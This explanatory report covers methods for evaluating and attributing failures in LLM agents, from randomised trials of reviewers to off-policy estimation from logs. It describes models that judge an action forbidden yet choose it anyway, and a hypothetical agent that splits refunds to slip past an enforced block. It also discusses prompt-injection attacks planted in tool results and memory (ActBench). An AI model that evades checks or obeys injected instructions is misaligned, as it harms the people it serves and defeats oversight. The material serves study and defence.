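All the agents in these experiments were small models. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to correct, so reviews might help it less, or might help with different calls. The gain also depends on the reviewer, so the shop can't assume that a person or a cheaper model would help as much as GPT-6 Luna.

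### A good judgment is not yet a good rule

Testing the judgment behind a rule is less expensive than running a randomised trial of this kind, but it doesn't measure the rule's effect. The shop could collect 500 refund proposals, label them as allowed or forbidden, and count how often its approval rule agrees with the labels. Two studies show how much that agreement rate can differ from the rule's actual effect.

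In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. The critic gave steps from failed runs a higher risk score than steps from successful ones 94% of the time. They then let it act on its predictions by either undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. The agent's success rates on HotPotQA questions with the best of four versions of the critic were as follows.

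| Agent | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |

The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax (90%), but that can't account for a loss of 25 points. According to Vasudev and colleagues, how well an agent copes with being interrupted matters most. If p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins, the change in success is p × r − (1 − p) × d. The critic therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 82%, so the critic should have helped, and over the full 202 tasks its warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d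 is probably too high, because an agent that rarely succeeds will often fail a second attempt even without a critic.

Here the judgment came from a separate model, whereas Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, asked whether a model's own safety judgment governs what it does. They wrote 240 scenarios in which the model could carry out an action but the stated policy forbade it, for example because consent was missing or the recipient lacked the right authority. They gave the model each scenario in two forms, one asking whether to allow or block the action and the other asking for the next tool call. The table gives results for 60 scenarios they had kept aside for testing.

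| | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged "block" but preferred the forbidden call | 16 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Effect on the action of shifting the judgment, relative to shifting the action directly | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The relevant information was still present in the models' internal activations when they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on activations recorded while the models judged actions could distinguish forbidden from permitted actions well above chance when applied to activations recorded while they chose.

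For the second row, Chen and colleagues altered the activations just before the model answered. One change pushed its judgment towards "block", and another of equal size pushed its choice away from the forbidden call. The first reliably shifted the judgment but barely moved the choice, and in Gemma it moved the choice slightly the wrong way. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they derived the second change from the preference it was meant to shift.

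A fairer test compared the push on the judgment with a random push of the same size, in a single text where the model first gave its verdict and then chose an action. The two pushes had no detectably different effect on the choice. However, the written verdict was "block" in every condition, so the push could not affect the action by changing the verdict, which is the most obvious way for a judgment to affect an action. In the terms of mediation analysis, the test measured a controlled direct effect, which gives little information about the path through the written verdict. That path seems to be strong, because when Chen and colleagues changed the verdict in the prompt from "allow" to "block", the models' preferences moved away from the forbidden call at least nine times as far as an internal push moved them.

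An agent that has to write down its verdict before acting may therefore behave better than these counts suggest. The size of any improvement is unknown, because the study measured preferences among a fixed list of calls, not complete runs. But the study shows that a model can prefer the forbidden action in every scenario even when it passes a test of its judgment on all of them.

Enforcing the verdict in software solves part of this problem, because the model can't override a block. The model can still respond to the block, though, so the shop needs to randomise enforcement. On its test system, the approval rule would check every proposed refund and save the verdict. If the verdict was "block", a coin flip would decide whether to enforce it or release the refund anyway. Approved refunds need no coin flip, because the rule doesn't change what happens to them.

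Suppose 90% of the refunds that the rule flags for blocking are forbidden, but the model sometimes responds to a block by splitting the refund into smaller amounts that pass. If 30% of the runs with an enforced block still end in a forbidden payment, the rule prevents only 60 forbidden payments per 100 blocks, rather than the 90 we would expect from the share of flagged refunds that are forbidden.

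## Tracing one failure to a step

Randomised experiments show how a component performs over many runs, but after a serious failure the shop will also want to know what went wrong in that run. Suppose a customer demands a refund for shoes worn for a year and tells the agent to ignore its usual rules. The agent looks up the account, decides to grant the refund, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The approval rule releases the payment because the amount matches the order record. Blaming the payment step wouldn't help much, because the agent had already decided to grant the refund.

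### Asking a model to read the transcript

The cheapest method is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step contains the decisive mistake. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked that step. Shah reports that the best model then available picked the marked step only about 14% of the time.

Newer results are mostly better, but they vary widely. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only the 126 shorter runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used all 184, plus 300 runs from a larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. In the DeFA method, a model works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then names the mistake.

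| Failed runs | Models | Method | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 from Who&When | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | One reading | 45–50% |
| 184 from Who&When | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | One reading | 15–18% |
| 184 from Who&When | The same three | DeFA | 49–53% |
| 300 from Who&When Pro | The same three | One reading | 68–72% |
| 300 from Who&When Pro | The same three | DeFA | 76–80% |

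The 58 longer runs can't fully explain the gap between the first two rows, because a judge that got 45% of the other 126 runs right and all 58 longer ones wrong would still score 31% on the full 184. Many of the wrong answers were only one step off, though. Counting those as correct raises GLM-5.2's score for one reading from 18% to 47%.

The failures in Who&When Pro are artificial: its creators replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then planted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of a planted error can be enough to identify it. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found 95% to 100% of the errors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% in one of these systems.

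Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on that system's labels. These models found nearly all the errors, but they had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which did not have this fine-tuning, lost at most 9.

Human labels are also imperfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations. People also can't tell from a log what the agent would have done if a step had gone differently, so the shop has to run the agent again with that step changed to find out.

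### Resampling every step

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, does the following for each step of the failed run:

1. Keep everything before the step as it was.
2. Let the model choose its action again, and let the run continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often the bad outcome occurs.
4. Subtract the original outcome (1 for a failure) from this rate, and calculate a confidence interval.

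Suppose the agent decides to pay in 30% of its attempts at the shoe request, and always carries out its decision.

| Step resampled | Forbidden payments in the new runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Account lookup | 30% | −70 points |
| Decision to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Refund call | 100% | 0 |
| Confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The account lookup has the same effect as the decision, although the lookup contained no error. Restarting the run at the lookup also gives the agent a new chance to decide, and that decision prevents the payment. Any step before the decision would show the same effect, so the size of an effect can't identify the cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In this example it is the decision to refund.

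### Fresh draws and shared draws

Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps to show that the answer also depends on how an evaluator treats chance in the later steps. In the shop, the chain might look like this, with 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one:

1. The agent chooses a greeting, which has no effect on the outcome.
2. It retrieves a policy passage, which is wrong half the time.
3. It chooses a format for its notes, which has no effect either.
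4. It makes a refund call that agrees with the passage 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

The failure score is the average of steps 2 and 4. Both steps were wrong in the run under investigation, so its score is 1. The table shows how much the average score changes when the evaluator resamples each step, first with fresh random draws for the later steps and then with the original ones (common random numbers).

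| Step resampled | Fresh draws | Original draws |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Format | −0.05 | 0 |
| Refund call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the evaluator resamples the greeting with fresh draws, the retrieval also runs again and returns the right passage half the time. The average score falls to 0.5, as it does when the evaluator resamples the retrieval itself. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain. With the original draws, a new greeting leaves the retrieval unchanged, so the greeting's effect is zero.

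But a step with an effect of zero may still have influenced the score. In about one run in ten, the random draw makes the refund call contradict the passage. Exactly one of the two is then right, so the score is 0.5 whether or not the passage is correct. Resampling the retrieval with the original draws therefore has an effect of exactly zero, even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size. More repetitions would not help, because the two paths cancel exactly, though only because steps 2 and 4 count equally towards the score.

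Mahale compared Shah's rule with choosing the step that has the largest effect under the original draws. Shah's rule identified the refund call in all 60 simulated runs, while the other rule identified the retrieval in 52. Both answers are reasonable. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the agent could still have avoided the outcome, so the shop might use it to decide where to place a check. The other rule finds the step whose own choice made the most difference, which might help the shop decide which component to repair.

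The result of Shah's rule also depends on the number of repetitions. An effect of −0.05 in this chain is distinguishable from zero only after about 35 repetitions. With 20, the interval for the refund call would usually include zero, and the rule would identify the retrieval instead.

### Following the chance of success through a run

Resampling a step measures the agent's chance of success just before that step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compare this chance before and after each step. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success given the history up to step t, the loss at that step is

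Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In a failed run, the losses add up to the chance of success at the start. This calculation also separates the steps in Mahale's chain, without using shared draws. The expected failure score starts at 0.50. The greeting adds nothing, the wrong retrieval adds 0.45, the format step adds nothing, and the refund call adds the last 0.05, which brings the score to 1. In the runs where the effects cancel, a wrong retrieval still adds 0.45, and the refund call then subtracts 0.45.

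Shen and colleagues applied the method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent that used Qwen3.6 27B, with about 331 restarts for each run. In 30 of the 47, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so no one step could properly be called the cause of the failure. The largest loss typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 81% of runs, the largest loss came at a step where the agent only read something, presumably because it then drew the wrong conclusion.

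Shen and colleagues also asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the first mistake need not cause the largest loss. The measurements are also noisy: when the researchers simulated their procedure on curves with a known answer, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with the procedure, but should still match it much more often than 7 times in 188.

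A more practical test is to restart the agent at the chosen point and see if that helps. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when their measurements favoured it would raise success from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the step a judge labelled as the mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the two GPT-6 judges each found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs. The calculation favours the measured points because it assumes they would never trigger a restart of a run that was going to succeed. In 240 actual restarts of failed runs, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

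### Two steps that fail only together

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the shop makes a forbidden payment only if the policy search returns a wrong passage and the approval rule then misses the error. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time, independently, so the payment happens in 9% of runs. In a run where both went wrong, the probability of the payment rose from 0.09 to 1, which leaves a rise of 0.91 to explain.

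| Method | Policy search | Approval rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one step, keep the other wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Resample one step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Change in risk as each step happened | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The first two methods count part of the effect twice. The third gives the right total but assigns most of it to the approval rule only because that step came second. The Shapley value averages over both orders. Keeping the policy search's mistake raises the risk by 0.21 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.455.

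Shah tested an estimator of these values on an artificial system with the same probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The estimator gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for the third. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

Shapley values take a lot of compute, because a run with ten steps has 1,024 sets of steps to keep or resample. Shah estimates them from a random sample of step orderings. Shapley values also require keeping later actions fixed when an earlier step is resampled, and those actions may not fit the changed run.

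### A step that could have prevented the failure

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps where a correction would have made a failed run succeed. A language model reads the step, what came before it and feedback on the failure, then proposes three corrected versions. The step scores 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

This measures whether a better step could have fixed the run, not whether the original step caused the failure. In the shoe example, the model might replace the account lookup with a transfer to a human colleague. That would prevent the forbidden payment, so the lookup would get a score of 1 even though nothing was wrong with it. Resampling compares a step with what the agent usually does at that point, whereas Bonagiri and colleagues compare it with the best of three suggestions.

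The score can also miss a cause. Suppose the agent retrieved a wrong passage and also misread the purchase date, and either mistake alone would have led to the payment. Correcting only one wouldn't prevent the payment, so both steps would score 0.

Chance can raise scores too. If an agent succeeds in 20% of fresh attempts from a given point regardless of the correction, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so an irrelevant step would get a score of 1 almost half the time. The evaluator can avoid this by running each correction many times and comparing its success rate with that of the unchanged step.

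CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) in mathematics, programming and web search, using GPT-5 Chat and two small Gemini models. In the web tasks, CausalFlow had a model predict whether each correction would work instead of running it. A manual check confirmed 91% of the repairs sampled on one web benchmark and 86% on the other. The repair prompts included the correct answer, and without it results fell by 21 points on the first benchmark and 6 on the second. On programming tasks, a simpler method that revised the whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. A developer can therefore often repair a failure without knowing which step caused it.

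In *DoVer* (2025), a model judge reads the log and suggests what went wrong. The system then edits the suspected instruction and runs the agents again. This recovered 18% to 28% of failed attempts on two sets of web tasks. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), Liu and Li put Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow in the strongest of three classes of evidence, because both change a step and check the outcome. An evaluator still has to report which of the two questions the experiment answered.

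### Testing a method on a known cause

The true cause of a real failure is usually unknown, so researchers test attribution methods on systems where they planted the cause themselves. In one of Shah's tests, only the middle of three steps mattered. The method identified that step and found no significant effect after it. For the four-step chain, Mahale calculated the correct effects by hand before running any code. Such tests can reveal errors in a method. But because these systems contain no language model, passing the tests doesn't show that the method works on an agent.

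Planting errors in real runs is more realistic but harder to do well. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions:

- The error is of a documented kind.
- A simple check for traces of the editing can't find it.
- The altered runs otherwise resemble unaltered ones.
- The labels don't depend on any of the methods under test.
- People confirm that the error is real.

Their own first set of planted errors failed the second condition because one simple rule found every edit. Their second set removed the pattern that rule detected, but they had not yet shown that it met all the other conditions, so they did not count either set as evidence about which method is best.

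The shop could plant an outdated passage in its policy search and check whether a method identifies that step. It should also continue the same runs without the passage, because some would fail anyway. If 60% fail with the passage and 30% fail without it, as many as half of the failures with the passage might have happened regardless. Counting the passage as the cause of every failure would make a good method look worse than it is.

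### From a step to a component

To learn about the policy search in general, the shop might trace a random sample of failures and add up the losses at every search step. This can still miss a component that always fails in the same way, as in the following example with two kinds of request.

| | Search returns the right passage half the time | Search always returns an outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
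| Chance of success before the search | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of success after a wrong passage | 10% | 10% |
| Loss at the search step | 40 points | 0 |
| Success with a search that is always right | 90% | 90% |
| Gain from repairing the search | 40 points | 80 points |

In the right-hand column, the search does more damage but shows no loss, because the chance of success before the step already reflects a mistake that is certain to happen. For the same reason, the gains and losses at any step average zero across all runs, including successful ones. Step results show where a run did better or worse than the agent's own average, which includes every permanent fault in its components. Resampling the search doesn't reveal the problem either, since it returns the same passage every time.

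The shop should therefore use step results to choose which components to test, then replace a suspected component and compare complete runs. It needs to run both versions of the agent, either on new requests or on the same failed ones. If it reran only the repaired agent on the failed requests, the repair would probably seem to help even if it did nothing. The original agent would also succeed on some of those requests at a second attempt, because some of them failed by chance.

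## When only logs are available

The shop can't always run both versions of its agent. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, or the question may concern real customers who won't repeat their conversations. The shop then has only its logs. Off-policy evaluation uses runs made under one rule to estimate how another rule would have performed.

Suppose a shop's agent sent some of its proposed refunds to a reviewer last year, and the shop wants to know how the year would have gone if all of them had been reviewed, or none. The shop can estimate this from its logs under three conditions. It has to know how likely each refund was to be reviewed. The logs have to contain every common cause of the review and the outcome. And each refund has to have had some chance of being reviewed and some chance of not being reviewed, a condition called positivity. If the shop always reviewed refunds above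 €500, its logs can't show what happens to those refunds without a review. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more runs under the same rule doesn't solve this problem.

If a program chose the refunds at random and recorded the probabilities, the first two conditions hold. If a team leader picked out suspicious refunds, the second condition fails unless the log records what made them suspicious.

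### Why long runs are a problem

Even a log that meets all three conditions may contain few useful runs. If a coin flip decided whether each proposed refund was reviewed, and every run had ten of them, only about one run in 1,024 would follow the "review everything" policy. Inverse probability weighting would give each such run a weight of 1,024. In a log of 2,280 runs, the estimate would depend on about two runs.

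| Decisions per run | Usable runs if each decision matches the new rule 50% of the time | Usable runs if each matches 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 2,052 |
| 3 | 285 | 1,662 |
| 5 | 71 | 1,346 |
| 10 | 2 | 795 |
| 20 | 0 | 277 |

Logs are therefore much better for judging a small change to the old rule than a new rule that often decides differently.

When the weights vary, evaluators use the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to estimate how many equally weighted runs would give about the same precision. Ten runs with equal weights count as ten. If one run has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the ten runs count as about 1.2.

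Some logs would need to be impractically large for any estimator to give a reliable answer. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves this with an agent that walks along one of two identical-looking corridors. At each step it can continue or go through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The evaluator wants to know how an agent that always continues would do, which depends on which corridor the first step leads to. A logged run that uses a gate doesn't reveal this. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, so positivity holds for each decision. Yet the number of logged runs needed for a 90% chance of the right answer grows from 43 with four steps to 143,982 with 24. Seven new runs of the agent that always continues would be enough at either length. Jajoo designed this as a worst case, and most logs will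 be more informative.

### What other estimators recover

Some outcomes happen during a run, and for these the evaluator can ignore later decisions. Let ρₜ be the probability of the logged action at step t under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one, and let Yₜ be 1 if the agent makes a forbidden payment at step t. Per-decision weighting then estimates the number of forbidden payments per run as

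average over runs of Σₜ (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) × Yₜ

A payment at the third coin flip gets a weight of at most 8 instead of 1,024, and 285 of the 2,280 runs provide information about that step. This doesn't help with an outcome known only at the end, such as whether the agent resolved the request. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the variance can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

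A doubly robust estimator extends the AIPW method from single reviews to whole sequences. It is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, but it can't make up for a lack of usable runs. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variation in outcomes, two usable runs give about as much precision as eight would without the predictions.

The shop can gain far more by estimating an effect over a shorter stretch of the run, such as the effect of reviewing one refund when later reviews go on as they did last year. This is the blip effect with the logged rule as the continuation rule. Each run then gets a weight of 2, and about half the runs fall on each side of the comparison. The result may be enough to decide which refunds to review first, but it doesn't measure the effect of reviewing every refund.

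Another approach weights each pair of situation and action by how often the new rule would produce it, which avoids multiplying probabilities along the run. This works when situations recur, so the shop would have to group similar contexts. Important differences within a group could bias the result.

### Results with language models

If the evaluator treats a model's whole reply as the action, the reply's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, and the weights become extreme after a single reply. *OTROPE* (2026) adds that companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities.

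Landesberg and Narayan weighted one configuration's logged answers to rank the other configurations on their chat prompts. Standard weights put only 38% of pairs in the right order. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the log to above 80%, but the ranking was still no better than guessing, with 47% of pairs in the right order. The log contained too few of the answers the other configurations would typically give, and smoothing can't add them. A high effective sample size is therefore not enough to make an estimate trustworthy.

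Their probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the original configuration, all the weights should have been equal, but recomputing the probabilities afterwards made the weights so uneven that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual one. A doubly robust method that combined the log with newly generated answers ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the new answers alone. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short outputs or choices among a few tools.

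In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared methods on complete runs from four benchmarks, including web shopping and household tasks. They made five versions of each new agent by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, then tried to rank the versions using another agent's logs. With half the actions random, the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation with the true ranking was −0.61 for ordinary weighting and −0.15 for a doubly robust method, even though both had access to the logged probabilities. Their own method learns from the logs to simulate the environment's responses, then runs the new agent in the simulation. Its average correlation was +0.82.

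That is promising, but most of the correlations are based on only five versions, and one has an interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The task was also easy in one respect, because an agent predictably does worse as more of its actions become random, whereas the shop would usually need to compare two competent agents.

When nobody can experiment, a log may contain little usable evidence. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) evaluated a language model's treatment choices against 500 hospital records and got an effective sample size of 1.9. One record carried two thirds of the total weight, even though they had capped 47% of the step-by-step ratios to keep the weights down. Their main estimates instead come from a model that predicts outcomes, so those estimates depend on that model being right.

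Shorter horizons are easier to handle. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, treated each turn of a health-coaching agent as a separate decision and had to cap at most 0.29% of their weights. Always using a tool scored 0.30 on their combined measure, and never using one scored 0.04. But when they reported user satisfaction and their objective measure separately, always using a tool scored slightly lower on each, so the result depends on how they weighted the parts for different users. Always using a tool also seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had seven users across four such groups, so this finding may describe only one or two people.

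### Causes missing from the log

A model's choice depends only on its context and its random draws, so a log that contains the full context includes everything else that could have influenced the choice. A hospital's log may be missing such influences, because a doctor may notice something about a patient and never write it down.

This advantage is limited in practice. Providers often hide a model's reasoning, which may influence both a tool call and the final reply. Details an evaluator leaves out when summarising a context, such as signs of a customer's intent or of a difficult request, can also become hidden causes. People make some of the decisions too, and their preferences can affect both what they choose and how they rate it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise writing, chooses a model known for it and then rates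 its answers highly. The log will make that model look better than it would be for other readers.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random. The evaluator uses the experiment to learn how people rate a given output for a given request, then has every model answer stored requests and averages the predicted ratings of those answers. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the new answers are enough to estimate each model's value. The log can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't needed to remove the bias. The proof covers only single replies. In a conversation with the shop's agent, a customer's hidden intent also affects the customer's later messages and, through them, the agent's later output.

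If the shop can't run even a small experiment, it can use sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. Frauen and colleagues recommend it for work with language models when evaluators doubt their assumptions. Suppose that after adjustment for everything in the log, runs with a web call succeed 6 points more often than runs without one. A hidden cause, such as a clearly described problem, could produce this difference if

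(its effect on success) × (how much more common it is in runs with a web call) = 6 points

| Hidden cause raises success by | It must be more common in runs with a web call by |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 points |
| 20 points | 30 points |
| 40 points | 15 points |
| 60 points | 10 points |

This simple version assumes that the hidden cause has the same effect with and without a web call. To judge whether such a cause is plausible, the shop can compare it with one it recorded. If the success rate is 20 points higher for warranty questions than for others, and warranty questions are 10 points more common in runs with a web call, failing to adjust for them would have shifted the result by 2 points. A hidden cause would need three times that influence to explain all 6 points. But if the 95% interval runs from 2 to 10 points, a hidden cause with the same influence as warranty questions would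 bring its lower end to zero.

The shop can also calculate the range of effects consistent with the log without assuming anything about hidden causes, a simple form of partial identification. Suppose 40% of runs had a web call and 70% of these succeeded, compared with 64% of the rest. If every run had had a web call, the success rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on what would have happened in the other 60%. If no run had had one, it could have been anywhere from 38% to 78%. The effect is thus between −50 and +50 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so any claim about the direction of an effect requires an assumption or an experiment.

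### The ActBench case

Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know whether attacks work better through service responses, such as the result of a tool call, or through local sources, such as files and the agent's memory. They could not answer this from the logs in ActBench, which contains 24,000 runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and one in which an attacker has planted text to make the agent act unsafely.

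Of the 9,199 successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9% came through service responses. This share is not by itself a good reason to protect services first, because 84.6% of the classified task pairs (225 of 266) had the attack placed there. The success rates were almost the same, at 57.9% for service responses and 56.5% for local sources.

After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of harm, the odds ratio for attacks through service responses compared with local sources was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference. The data are thus compatible with odds of success more than a third lower through service responses, or twice as high. Part of the problem was limited positivity, because only one attack method used both routes, with 195 task pairs for services and 12 for local sources.

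Measurement errors could also have produced a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found the point where the agent first saw the attack in 97% of runs with service responses but only 69% of runs with local sources. Among those runs, local sources looked more dangerous (65.8% against 58.5%). Pakhomov and Nijkamp abandoned the comparison because local sources fell below the 70% minimum they had set for each route before looking at any outcomes.

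The harmless versions of the tasks served as what statisticians call a negative control. They contained no attack, but agents still failed 13.5% of those in the service group and 8.8% of those in the local group, so the two groups of tasks must have differed in some other way. The shop could run a similar check by testing whether web calls appear to affect something they can't have changed, such as the size of the customer's previous order.

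### What a log should contain

Evaluators have to decide in advance what to record, because they can't recover most of this information later. Kirgis and colleagues ask for the agent's inputs, every step of its execution, its final output and the grading. The inputs can be hard to collect because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider may each add instructions. Mahale lists twelve requirements for tracing and replaying a decision. The following combines both lists with what the weighting methods need.

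| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full context at each decision, including the tools on offer | Adjusting for common causes |
| The proposed action, the executed action, and the probability of each permitted option | Weighting runs and checking positivity |
| Which earlier output each step used | Tracing an outcome back through the run |
| The key for each random draw | Replaying a run with the same luck |
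| Tool results and the time of each reading | Rebuilding what the agent saw |
| Versions of the model, software and hardware | Separating a change in the agent from a change around it |
| The grader's input, instructions and decision | Separating better behaviour from more lenient grading |
| Blocked calls and unfinished runs | Avoiding comparisons of selected runs |

Mahale notes that keys for random draws add no overhead if developers plan for them, but can't be added afterwards. Storing the model's token probabilities adds the most overhead. A router, or a rule that picks refunds for review, has only one probability to log per decision, so developers have little reason to leave it out.

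### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness. According to Mahale, a regulation of July 2026 postponed the logging duty for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation was not postponed, so since 2 August 2026 a person refused credit on the basis of such a system's output has been able to demand an explanation, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the system's logs until 16 months later.

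The right is also limited. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Mahale reads the text as not requiring it to explain how the system produced its output. Providers must also investigate serious incidents, and that duty is already in force.

Even from December 2027, a log could comply with the Act and still be useless for causal analysis. Mahale reads the Act as setting minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification and letting other providers choose how much detail to log. A European standard for logging was still in draft in August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so by the time someone disputes a decision, only the documentation may remain.
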